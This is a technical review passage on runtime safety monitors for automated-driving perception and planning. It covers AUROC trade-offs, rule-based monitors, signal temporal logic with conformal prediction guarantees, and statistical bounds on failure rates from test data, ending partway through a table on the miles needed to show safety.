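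The advantage over a single frame is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Yatbaz and colleagues trained each version three times, and TRIM's AUROC varied by only about 0.003, but every run used the same 150 test scenes. On the 140 validation scenes, TRIM scored 0.736. Changing the scenes can therefore affect AUROC more than adding three frames, although tuning the settings on the validation scenes may explain some of that gap. The test AUROC of 0.704 is also the best of seven combinations of layers compared on the test scenes, so it is probably slightly too high.

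Other versions of the monitor were trained to predict whether the detector would miss something in a later frame. Their AUROC was 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.687 for 1.5 seconds. A monitor could score well on this task without giving early warning, just by recognising an error that has already begun, because a pedestrian the detector misses now may still be missed half a second later.

### What 95% recall costs

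If a carmaker sets TRIM to catch 95% of the error frames, it raises about 872 correct alarms. The false alarm rate at this setting is 75.9%, so the 5,101 error-free frames produce about 3,870 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in five is correct. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of recall.

| Recall | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
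| 50% | 459 | 1,220 | 27% |
| 80% | 734 | 2,560 | 22% |
| 90% | 826 | 3,270 | 20% |
| 95% | 872 | 3,870 | 18% |
| Alarm on every frame | 918 | 5,101 | 15% |

At 95% recall, a TRIM alarm raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%. Silence is more informative, since TRIM would stay silent on about 1,275 frames and just 46 of them, or 3.6%, would contain a miss. However, it would be silent on only about a fifth of frames.

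The extra frames help at this setting, since the single-frame version would raise about 300 more false alarms. But at 99% recall, every version raised an alarm on at least 91.9% of the error-free frames.

TRIM's AUROC barely changed between training runs, but its recall at the default threshold had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so engineers would have to set the threshold again each time they retrained the monitor.

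### Why earlier monitors scored higher

The AUROC of 0.704 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.933 because the monitors had different errors to find. In the earlier test, a frame counted as an error if the detector missed a single object anywhere around the car. *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) counted only misses inside an ellipse around the car. All three tests used CenterPoint on nuScenes.

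| What made a frame an error | Error frames | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any missed object around the car, with a required IoU of 0.7 | 98% | 0.933 |
| A missed object in an ellipse 50 m long and 20 m wide, with a required IoU of 0.7 | 75% | 0.809 |
| A missed road user in the corridor ahead, with centres matched within 3 m | 15% | 0.704 |

When 98% of frames count as errors, the other 2% probably show quiet streets with hardly anything to detect. A monitor can then score well by distinguishing quiet streets from busy ones, but that is much less useful for judging whether the detector has missed someone directly ahead on a busy street.

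The summary statistics may also explain part of the drop, since they scored only 0.732 even under the easiest definition. Running a whole-map monitor on TRIM's error marks would separate the two effects.

Restricting the monitor's input to the area that matters has had mixed results. Yatbaz and colleagues removed all lidar points outside the ellipse before computing the monitor's activations. This raised the AUROC on nuScenes from 0.770 to 0.809 but lowered it on KITTI from 0.835 to 0.738. KITTI has labels only for the area in front of the car, so there were fewer irrelevant points to remove.

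### Camera detectors and the choice of threshold

Layer Feature Attention, the monitor in *LFA*, learns which layers of a camera detector to rely on. It averages every channel in each of four layers, then combines the results using an attention mechanism that computes a weight for each layer. Keser and Knoll tested it with Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them, and DETR, which outputs all its boxes at once. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any labelled vehicle or person.

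Each dataset was split into three parts, one to train the detectors, one to train the monitor and one to test the monitor. The KITTI images were split 60/20/20, but the paper doesn't describe any step to keep images from the same drive together, so the KITTI scores may be too high.

| Data and detector | AUROC, last layer only | AUROC, Layer Feature Attention | Errors missed, last layer only | Errors missed, Layer Feature Attention |
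|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.891 | 0.912 | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.793 | 0.842 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.774 | 0.805 | 33.3% | 13.2% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.697 | 0.716 | 4.2% | 3.1% |

Layer Feature Attention has the highest AUROC in all four tests, but with DETR on KITTI it missed 3.5 times as many errors as the last-layer monitor. This can happen because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while the share of missed errors depends on the threshold chosen. A lower threshold would have caught more errors, but the higher AUROC doesn't guarantee that Layer Feature Attention would raise fewer false alarms than the last-layer monitor at 94% recall.

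DETR's errors on KITTI appear to have been common, although Keser and Knoll suggest they were so rare that the data were badly unbalanced. The paper also reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If that score refers to the error frames, about 96% of the last-layer monitor's alarms were correct. Given the monitor's AUROC, such high precision is possible only if more than half of the frames contained an error.

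The 3.1% of missed errors in the last row looks excellent, but Keser and Knoll give no false alarm rate to set beside it. A minimum follows from the AUROC. If a monitor has recall *r* at false alarm rate *f*, lowering the threshold can't reduce its recall, so the area *A* under its curve is at least *r*(1 − *f*). Rearranging gives:

*f* ≥ 1 − *A*/*r*

An area under the ROC curve of *A* = 0.716 and a recall of *r* = 0.969 imply that the monitor raised an alarm on at least 26% of the error-free frames, or at least 54% if the curve has the usual bowed shape.

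The learned weights differed between datasets. With Faster R-CNN, the second layer received half the weight on KITTI, while the third received two thirds on BDD100K, perhaps because that dataset has more varied weather and lighting. Giving all layers equal weight on KITTI lowered the AUROC only from 0.842 to 0.820 but raised the share of missed errors from 19.9% to 27.8%.

Some of the false alarms on KITTI came from frames with incomplete labels, including one with unlabelled distant vehicles and another with an unlabelled bicycle. Keser and Knoll take this as a sign that the monitor can reveal gaps in the labels. However, the detector had found the unlabelled objects in both examples, so the alarms were still false as warnings of a missed object, unless the detector had also missed something else that nobody had labelled. The examples also don't show how common such cases are.

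### Do activations add anything?

A monitor that can predict errors from activations may not need them, because the same information may be available more easily elsewhere. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on two other kinds of model. LaneSegNet maps the lanes around the car, and VAD plans the car's path from camera images. For each model, they trained one monitor on internal activations, one on information visible from outside the model, and one on both.

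For LaneSegNet, a monitor using the model's activations predicted large errors in lane shape with an AUROC of 0.780, while one using its predicted lanes reached 0.825. For VAD, a monitor using the activations scored 0.868 at predicting when the planned path would differ from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average, while one using the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. In both cases, adding the activations to the other inputs gave no statistically clear improvement.

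The planned path partly defines the error in that VAD test, so the comparison favours the visible information. Advani and colleagues therefore also predicted when the planned path would touch the road boundary, using map data that neither monitor had. The monitor using visible information still scored higher, at 0.818 against 0.780. For plans that came within a metre of another road user, both scored about 0.70.

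In the same study, the driving command alone, such as "turn left", predicted errors in the planned direction with an AUROC of 0.795. This high score means very little, because it reflects that such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharp bends, where the errors were most common, every monitor was close to chance.

A monitor for missed objects could score well in the same way, by detecting crowded streets. TRIM's baselines include the highest confidence score but not the number of detected objects or the car's speed, so it's unclear how much of its 0.704 a simple object count would achieve. The audit doesn't settle the question for object detectors, because a planner always outputs a path to inspect, while a detector that misses a pedestrian may output nothing there. But the same test could show whether adding activations improves a monitor that already has the object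 list and the car's speed.

### Rules that people can read

None of these networks outputs a reason for its alarms. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor built from rules that engineers can read. The rules use eight facts about each image, including weather, type of street, time of day, brightness and contrast, and do not use the detector's activations.

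The monitor groups similar conditions into "data clouds", each with a typical example called a prototype. If **o** is the list of current conditions, **p** the prototype and *σ* the spread of the cloud, the degree of membership is:

*μ* = 1 / (1 + ‖**o** − **p**‖²/*σ*²)

Membership is 1 at the prototype and falls gradually with distance, which is why the method is called fuzzy. Each cloud has an if-then rule that predicts whether the detector will be reliable when conditions resemble the cloud's prototype.

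Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 BDD100K images and the errors of YOLOv5, a widely used camera detector. The monitor formed ten clouds, two of them unreliable. The prototypes of those two were a dark city street on a clear night and an overcast city street by day. They converted the clouds into a written specification of where the detector may operate. An engineer can question this specification directly, but cannot do the same with TRIM's 1,920 numbers.

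They also used the clouds in a safety argument about stopped cars ahead. They multiplied the detector's miss rate in the eight reliable clouds, 0.23, by the chance of meeting a stopped car in any frame, 0.0022, and assumed that every miss causes a crash. This gives 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about one every three minutes at ten frames per second. That estimate is far too pessimistic, because by their own account a crash would take 14 consecutive misses, but the assumption behind it is explicit, so a reader can replace it.

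The monitor did very badly as an alarm. On 2,626 other images, limited to the 87% that met the specification, its safety gain was 0.0175 and its residual hazard was 0.397, which implies that it caught about 4% of the frames with a miss. Random guessing had a safety gain of 0.202. For misses of a stopped car ahead, the monitor's safety gain was zero. Its availability cost was lower than that of random guessing (0.014 compared with 0.236), but any monitor that rarely raises an alarm will have a low availability cost.

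These results don't support the abstract's claim that the monitor improved safety more than existing ones. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little safety to gain because they tested the monitor only in conditions where the detector was reliable, but the detector missed something in about 41% of the test frames. In the table of results, safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same share of error frames for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47, so comparisons between monitors are rough.

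The test also gave the monitor the weather, street type and time of day from labels supplied with the images. A car would have to infer these and would sometimes get them wrong.

### Uses for a weak alarm

In their 2024 papers, Yatbaz and colleagues describe an alarm as a reason to hand control to the driver or perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping safely. Keser and Knoll suggest similar responses. TRIM raises four false alarms for every correct one, so neither response would be practical. The TRIM paper instead proposes combining its output with other evidence in a larger diagnostic or fallback system. For example, a geometric lidar check could use a more sensitive setting while TRIM's score is high, although someone would have to test whether the combination works better than the lidar check alone.

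False alarms do much less harm when a monitor is used on recordings than when it runs on the road. A company with more recordings than it can label could send the frames with the highest scores to its labellers first. At TRIM's 50% setting, labellers would check about 1,680 of the 6,019 test frames and find 459 with a miss, compared with about 256 in a random sample of the same size.

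## Monitors that check driving rules over time with a statistical guarantee

A learned monitor such as TRIM outputs a score, and engineers have to determine by testing what a given score means. Other monitors start from a readable driving rule, such as "the gap ahead stayed safe for the last 0.4 seconds". The monitor estimates the margin by which the car kept the rule, then subtracts an allowance for its own errors. If the result is above zero, the monitor certifies that moment as safe. Engineers set the allowance with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set a bound that holds with a chosen probability, often 90%.

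The 90% guarantee applies to all moments of driving taken together. Dangerous moments are rare, so a monitor can meet the guarantee and still label a large share of them as safe.

### From a rule to a margin

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Each condition becomes a function *h* of the traffic situation, which is negative when the car breaks the condition and zero or more otherwise. If the car must keep a gap of 10 metres, *h* is the gap minus 10. The value of *h* is the margin by which the car kept or broke the condition. Four operations turn such margins into the margin of a whole rule:

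- "always" takes the smallest margin in the period
- "at some time" takes the largest margin in the period
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two margins
- "A or B" takes the larger of the two.

Suppose the car ahead brakes gently and then speeds up again. At ten frames per second, the last 0.4 seconds include five frames.

| Seconds ago | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap ahead (m) | 12.0 | 11.7 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
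| Margin (m) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The rule "the gap was always at least 10 metres" has a margin of 1.5 metres, and "the gap was at least 10 metres at some time" has a margin of 2.0 metres. If the car must also keep clear of traffic on its left, where its smallest margin was 0.6 metres, the combined rule has a margin of 0.6 metres. A single frame with a gap of 9.8 metres would make the "always" margin −0.2 metres, which would mean the car had broken the rule.

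*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses only rules about the past. This makes the monitor's task easier because it never has to predict what other drivers will do. However, its certificate covers only the recent past, such as the last 0.4 or 1.6 seconds, and gives no assurance about what happens next.

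Some driving rules are hard to write in this form because checking them requires tracking particular road users through a sequence of events, for example to determine who reached a junction first and who must therefore yield. *Scene Flow Specifications* presents a language that can refer to the same vehicle at different times. The language could express 110 of 114 driving rules, compared with 87 for earlier approaches.

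### Rules for detections and tracks

Signal temporal logic suits a fixed list of quantities, but the number of objects a detector reports can change from frame to frame. PerceMon, an earlier tool (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), uses an extended logic with phrases such as "for every object in this frame". Its rules can refer to an object's class, confidence score, tracking ID and bounding box, and can compare these between frames.

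Balakrishnan and colleagues give two example rules. The first requires that any object detected away from the edges of the image with a confidence above 0.8 was also detected in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. The second requires an object's bounding box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. Neither rule needs labels, so a car could check both while driving.

These rules catch inconsistent detections, which are only some of the errors that matter. If the detector never finds the pedestrian behind the van, neither rule raises an alarm, because there is no detection to check. If it finds the pedestrian as soon as they step out, the first rule may raise a false alarm, because a confident detection has appeared in the middle of the image without an earlier one. If the detector loses a pedestrian for three frames, the first rule raises an alarm only when it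 detects them again, after the dangerous gap is over.

The team ran PerceMon in the CARLA simulator on scenes with a cyclist crossing after sunset and a partly hidden pedestrian. They measured its computing time, but not how many detector errors it caught. Checking a frame took about 7 microseconds with two objects and about 600 microseconds with ten. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects a rule compares at once, so rules about pairs of objects are practical, but rules about groups of five may not be.

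*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses a related logic to check recordings. One example rule requires each new object to receive a class within one second and then keep it. In a short KITTI sequence, a detector broke the rule by changing a cyclist's class to pedestrian within three frames. When the researchers treated KITTI's own labels as a detector's output, their tool also found mismatches in the labels.

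Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as a reason for such a rule, but the rule relies on each object keeping the same ID. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history each time it reclassified the pedestrian. If it also assigned a new ID, the pedestrian would have appeared as a series of new objects, each with one class, and the rule would have to match objects by their overlapping boxes.

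### Allowing for the monitor's own errors

Measurement errors make the margin inaccurate. If a car uses sensor data to estimate the gap ahead and overestimates it by 2 metres, the margin can look comfortable even though the car is breaking the rule. Conformal prediction sets an allowance for such errors without assuming that they follow any particular distribution.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction. Applied to a margin, it works as follows:

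1. Train the model that predicts the margin, then stop changing it.
2. Run it on *n* calibration cases that it has never seen and for which the true margin is known.
3. For each case, compute the error *e*, the predicted margin minus the true one. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉, where *a* is the permitted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the allowance, *C*.
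5. For each new case, subtract *C* from the predicted margin.

The result is a lower bound on the true margin that holds with probability at least 1 − *a*. With 1,066 calibration cases and *a* = 0.1, (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*) is 960.3, so *C* is the 961st smallest error. If *C* is 0.82 metres, a predicted margin of 3 metres gives a bound of 2.18 metres, and the monitor certifies the moment as safe. A predicted margin of 0.5 metres gives a bound of −0.32 metres, so the monitor issues no certificate, although the car may well have kept the rule.

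The proof relies on ranking the errors. If the new case is of the same kind as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,067 positions. The chance that it falls in one of the first 961 is 961/1,067, or 90.07%. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a poor model has large errors, which lead to a large allowance and few certificates.

Stricter guarantees need more data. A 90% guarantee takes at least nine calibration cases, and a 99.9% guarantee takes at least 999. With exactly 999, the allowance is the largest error among them. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that even with about 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the bound will typically hold in 88% to 92% of new cases, depending on which calibration cases the researchers happened to draw.

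In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) combined this method with signal temporal logic to predict whether a system will break a rule. In one test, a simulated car had to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre around a long bend. They used 700 drives to train the predictor, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing, and set *a* to 0.05. For each of two steering systems, the bound held in 95 of the 100 test drives, which exactly met the 95% target. With one of the systems, one drive that the monitor had certified broke the rule.

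They calibrated on the error in the whole rule's margin, so each new rule needs a new allowance. Their alternative method bounds the error at each future time step and calculates the rule's margin from those bounds. This shows which part of a rule is at risk, but it divides the permitted failure rate among all the steps. For an aircraft simulation with 200 steps and *a* = 0.05, the bound at each step may fail only 0.025% of the time, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. They had 5,680 flights, but only 200 calibration drives for the car, which were too few to use this method.

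### What exchangeability requires

The argument about ranks holds only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, point out that this is weaker than the usual assumption that all cases are independent. Several new cases can be related to each other, as long as each one, taken alone, is exchangeable with the calibration cases.

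Driving logs violate this assumption if researchers treat every frame as a calibration case, because frames from the same segment are very similar. Luo and colleagues therefore take one random trajectory from each scene. Hoxha and colleagues take either one random moment or the worst moment from each scenario, so their *n* is the number of scenarios.

Exchangeability also fails if the car drives somewhere unlike the places in the calibration set. An allowance calibrated in dry weather in Phoenix carries no guarantee for snow in another city, although researchers can sometimes correct for such a shift.

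### The test on Waymo's Motion Dataset

Hoxha and colleagues trained their monitors on 50,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset's Motion data, calibrated them on 1,066 and tested them on 567. Each scenario lasts 8.8 seconds and has 88 timesteps, so the test set covers 49,896 timesteps, or about 83 minutes. The monitors estimate seven margins, including the car's clearance in front, to the left and to the right.

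The monitors take small overhead pictures of the scene as input, not camera images, although the study calls them vision-based. The team drew these pictures, 64 pixels by 64, from the recorded positions of road users. A program could compute the true margins exactly from those positions, but the network has to estimate them from the picture. The test leaves out glare, rain and hidden pedestrians. If the model that drew the dataset's boxes missed a pedestrian, that pedestrian is absent from both the picture and the true margin. A real car would have to draw the picture from its own detector's output, which would leave out any objects the detector missed, and those are the objects a monitor for missed objects needs to find.

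The team compared two designs. The rolling monitor predicts the seven current margins at each timestep and stores them. To check a rule about the last 0.4 seconds, it subtracts the allowance from each stored margin and then takes the minimum or maximum. The semantic monitor directly predicts the minimum and maximum of each margin over five periods, 70 numbers in total, and then subtracts the allowance.

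The allowance can be much smaller if it is subtracted from the margin for the whole rule instead of from each frame's margin. In the earlier example, the true margins were 2.0, 1.7, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9 metres. Suppose a monitor predicts 2.2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.7 and 3.4 metres. Its largest error in a single frame is 1.5 metres. But the "always" rule depends only on the smallest margin, which is 1.6 metres in the predictions and 1.5 in reality, so the error for the rule is only 0.1 metres. An allowance for single frames has to cover the 1.5-metre error, and longer periods give more chances for a large error.

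Both designs can check new combinations of rules without retraining. Taking minimums and maximums never enlarges an error, so if the bound on each input is low enough, the bound on any rule built from those inputs is too. The team could have used one allowance for all rules at once, but for the published results they calculated a smaller one for each rule from the stored calibration errors. The 90% guarantee therefore applies to each rule separately.

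The table shows the results for "always" rules when the guarantee applies to a random moment in a random scenario. Hoxha and colleagues classify rules *p*ₛ, *p*τ and *p*ₕ as safety-critical. Each allowance is in the units of its margin, so allowances can be compared within a row but not always between rows.

| Rule and period | Timesteps truly safe | Semantic: allowance | Semantic: certified | Rolling: allowance | Rolling: certified |
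|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front clearance, 0.1 s | 100% | 0.81 | 98.1% | 0.91 | 98.1% |
| Front clearance, 0.4 s | 100% | 0.82 | 96.9% | 1.64 | 91.0% |
| Front clearance, 1.6 s | 100% | 1.91 | 85.5% | 2.94 | 74.4% |
| *p*ₛ, 0.4 s | 96% | 2.11 | 85.0% | 2.25 | 71.9% |
| *p*τ, 0.4 s | 62% | 1.92 | 32.6% | 2.03 | 16.3% |
| *p*ₕ, 0.4 s | 40% | 3.88 | 21.2% | 4.93 | 14.1% |
| *p*ₛ, *p*τ and *p*ₕ together, 0.4 s | 34% | 4.48 | 2.6% | 5.31 | 0.2% |

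The semantic monitor has the smaller allowance in every row, and its advantage on front clearance is largest over the longer periods, as expected from the argument about late subtraction. But the two monitors differ both in what the network predicts and in when they subtract the allowance. Calibrating the rolling monitor on the finished minimum, as Lindemann and colleagues do with their predictor, would show how much each difference contributes to the smaller allowance.

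Both designs did far better than a baseline that splits the permitted 10% among all the margins and timesteps in a rule. The baseline certified 46.4% of timesteps for front clearance over 1.6 seconds.

Only rules that the recorded cars sometimes broke can be used to test whether a monitor detects violations. The cars kept the front-clearance rule at every timestep, so even a monitor that certified everything would have made no mistakes on it. The front-clearance rows therefore give no evidence about danger, although they look like the strongest results. The same is true of a rule for lane changes, which combines front, left and right clearance and for which the paper reports no false certificates.

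The car satisfied all three safety-critical rules at 34% of timesteps, but the better monitor could certify only 2.6%. The combined margin is the smallest of the three rules' margins, and the allowance for error has to cover the worst error among them. A car that reacted whenever the monitor couldn't certify safety would be reacting almost all the time.

### How a third of the unsafe moments passed as safe

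Under the guarantee, a monitor can still certify a large share of unsafe timesteps as safe, as the results for the rule *p*ₛ show. The car kept this rule at 96% of timesteps. The semantic monitor certified 85.0% of all timesteps as safe, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct, but it also certified 31.9% of the unsafe timesteps as safe. The counts for 10,000 timesteps show that these figures are consistent.

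| | Truly safe (9,600) | Truly unsafe (400) |
|---|---|---|
| **Certified safe (8,500)** | 8,372 | 128 |
| **Not certified (1,500)** | 1,228 | 272 |

The 128 wrong certificates are 1.5% of all certificates, but they cover 32% of the unsafe timesteps. The 98.5% precision is only slightly better than the 96% that certifying every timestep would have achieved.

If a missing certificate counts as an alarm, these figures can be compared with those for other monitors. The semantic monitor raised an alarm at 68% of the unsafe timesteps, with a false alarm rate of about 13%. The rolling monitor certified 10.4% of the unsafe timesteps as safe, so it caught about 90% of them, but its false alarm rate was about 26%. The semantic monitor certifies more timesteps and has the smaller allowance, but it is the more dangerous of the two for this rule unless false alarms are very harmful.

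None of this breaks the 90% guarantee, which allows the bound to fail at 1,000 of the 10,000 timesteps. Only 400 timesteps are unsafe, so the monitor could have certified all of them as safe and still met the guarantee. In general, if a group makes up a share *g* of all cases, a permitted failure rate of *a* limits the failure rate within the group to *a*/*g*. Here that is 0.1/0.04, or 250%, so the guarantee does not limit the failure rate among unsafe timesteps.

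The failures also tend to occur at unsafe moments, where they do the most harm. A monitor can wrongly certify an unsafe moment only by overestimating the margin, and a network trained mostly on safe traffic will probably skew its estimates towards the margins it has usually seen. The results for the other two rules, *p*τ and *p*ₕ, fit this explanation. They had the same 90% guarantee, but the recorded cars broke them much more often, and the semantic monitor certified 7.4% of the unsafe timesteps for *p*τ and 2.0% for *p*ₕ.

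Engineers could lower the permitted failure rate, *a*, to protect the unsafe moments too. To ensure that the monitor certifies no more than 10% of them, *a* would have to be 10% of 4%, or 0.004. The allowance would then be the 1,063rd smallest of the 1,066 calibration errors, so it would depend on a few extreme cases and would probably be much larger.

### What a guarantee for the whole scenario costs

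Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated a stricter guarantee, under which at least 90% of scenarios must satisfy the bound at every timestep. For this, they took the largest error from each calibration scenario instead of the error at one random moment, and sorted these errors as before.

With this guarantee, neither monitor certified any unsafe timestep in the Waymo test, but the guarantee required a much larger allowance. For *p*ₛ, the semantic monitor's allowance rose from 2.11 to 6.02, and the share of timesteps it certified fell from 85.0% to 52.0%. If each missing certificate were treated as an alarm, the monitor would have flagged every unsafe timestep, but with a false alarm rate of about 46%. For *p*τ, the certified share fell from 32.6% to 4.3%, and with all three safety-critical rules together it fell to zero.

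The stricter guarantee also changes which monitor does better on front clearance. The rolling monitor's allowance is 4.27 for any period, because the worst single-frame error in a whole scenario covers every shorter period within it. Over 0.4 seconds, the rolling monitor certified 75.4% of timesteps and the semantic one 64.1%, but the semantic monitor still certified more for *p*ₛ. The paper's text describes the rolling monitor as better on both datasets under this guarantee, but in the results for the other dataset, a simulated crossroads, the semantic monitor is slightly ahead.

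Even this guarantee is modest for a car in daily use, because an hour of driving contains about 409 periods of 8.8 seconds and the bound may fail at some point in up to 41 of them on average. The monitors did better than that in the test, but the calibration and test scenarios came from randomly dividing a single Waymo split intended for interactive traffic. Random division makes the two sets exchangeable almost by design, which is the method's main assumption. The test therefore confirms that the method works when that assumption holds, but gives little evidence about how it would work in a new city.

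### Calibrating on unsafe cases

To limit missed alarms, engineers can calibrate a monitor on unsafe cases alone. Luo and colleagues collect cases in which another road user came too close and record how safe the prediction software had rated each one. They set the alarm threshold so that the monitor would have missed only a few of these cases. A new unsafe case is equally likely to take any rank among them by this rating, so the guarantee applies to the share of unsafe cases that the monitor misses.

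This takes only a few dozen unsafe examples. If one moment were picked at random from each scenario, about 43 of the 1,066 Waymo calibration cases would break *p*ₛ. With those cases ranked from least to most safe-looking, the 40th would set a threshold that misses at most 10% of new unsafe cases. The ordinary 90% guarantee, calibrated on the same data, does not limit the share of unsafe cases missed. However, the new threshold could cause considerably more false alarms.

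Luo and colleagues tested the method on nuScenes, using 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration and a widely used program to predict road users' paths. The share of missed alarms stayed within the permitted limit of about 5%, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. The monitors for missed objects had far higher false alarm rates, but this task was easier because the program started from the labelled positions of road users instead of finding them in sensor data.

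A monitor can meet the guarantee and still not be useful. In a separate test with a robot gripper, Luo and colleagues replaced the safety score with random numbers. The share of missed alarms stayed within its limit, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

Calibrating on unsafe cases also makes the guarantee independent of how common those cases are. The guarantee can therefore still hold if the dataset contains too many of them, as a dataset selected for difficult traffic probably does. However, the unsafe cases in the dataset must resemble those on the road. For example, a threshold set using cars that cut in too closely carries no guarantee for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

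The guarantee also limits only the average chance of a miss, and misses can come in clusters. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for individual drivers, most of whom will never face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. If an unusual situation makes the monitor fail in one car, it may do the same in every other car in the fleet that meets that situation.

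## How much a recording can prove about rare failures

Clustered misses are a problem for testing as well as for a fleet. One easy situation can produce many successes, just as one unusual situation can cause many misses, so a long run of successes can be weaker evidence than its length suggests. This matters most when a test finds no failures. In *Perception Simplex*, for example, a lidar-based check missed none of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and how far above depends on how many separate trials those labels amount to.

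### The rule of three

Suppose a monitor fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

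If a monitor handles *n* independent cases without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3/*n*. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, at least 95% of tests of this size would have produced a failure. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the test can't show that. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

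For 7,565 independent trials, the bound is 0.04%, or about one missed obstacle in 2,500. But the 7,565 labels come from only 16 segments, and many show the same car or person a tenth of a second apart. An algorithm that finds a parked van in one frame will almost certainly find it in the next, so the second success adds very little evidence. Errors also repeat across frames. The ten apparent misses caused by split boxes all came from a single second of driving.

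### An honest sample size

The bound changes greatly with what counts as one trial.

| One trial | Number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A label in one frame | 7,565 | 0.04% of labels |
| A physical object, if each poses a risk for 5 seconds on average | About 150 | 2% of objects |
| A segment | 16 | 17% of segments |

(For 16 trials the approximation 3/*n* is a little too high, so the table gives the exact figure.) A segment counts as a failure if the algorithm misses even one obstacle in it, so the 17% in the last row is an upper limit on the share of segments that fail, not on the share of obstacles missed. The test can't rule out a flaw that would show up in one segment out of six.

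Researchers can also calculate an effective sample size between these extremes. If each segment contains *m* labels and *ρ* is the correlation between two results from the same segment, then:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0 this gives 7,565, and with *ρ* = 1 it gives 16. A correlation of just 0.1 reduces the sample to 157 and raises the bound to 1.9%. Researchers can't estimate *ρ* from a test without failures, because every result is the same. They would have to borrow a value from a similar test in which some failures occurred.

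The right unit for counting trials depends on what might cause a failure. If the cause is an object's odd shape, each new object is a separate trial. If it is heavy rain, each rainy drive is one trial. If it is a badly calibrated lidar, each car is one trial. Waymo recorded its original Perception segments in three cities, so they give at most three trials of any weakness that depends on how a city builds its roads. Researchers should therefore report the number of segments, drives and places alongside the number of frames.

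Small samples also make the result sensitive to human judgement. If one of the apparent misses that the researchers ruled out had been real, the bound for segments would have risen from 17% to 26%.

Using more of the dataset would help somewhat. The lidar check needs no training, so researchers could run it on all 1,000 or so segments with public 3D labels. If they found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to 0.3% of segments, which would still allow a failure about every 1.9 hours of driving.

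### Miles and road deaths

Serious crashes are far rarer than that. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, gave the best-known calculation of how much driving it would take to prove that a self-driving car is safe. They wrote the confidence *C* after *n* failure-free miles as *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, where *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. This is the equation behind the rule of three. Solving for *n* gives:

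*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

The US fatality rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to do that, and longer if there were any deaths. Estimating the same rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

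The official rate has changed little since. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10. One death per 100 million miles is a round figure slightly stricter than either rate, and meeting it under the rule of three takes 300 million miles without a death.

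Waymo's Motion Dataset has 574 hours of driving, or about 14,000 miles at an assumed average of 25 mph. The table compares that distance with the miles needed to support three claims. It uses Kalra and Paddock's rates for reported crashes and injuries, and the 2026 rate for deaths.

| Claim, with 95% confidence and no events | Miles needed | Multiple of the Motion Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million | 110 |
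| Fewer than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 270 |
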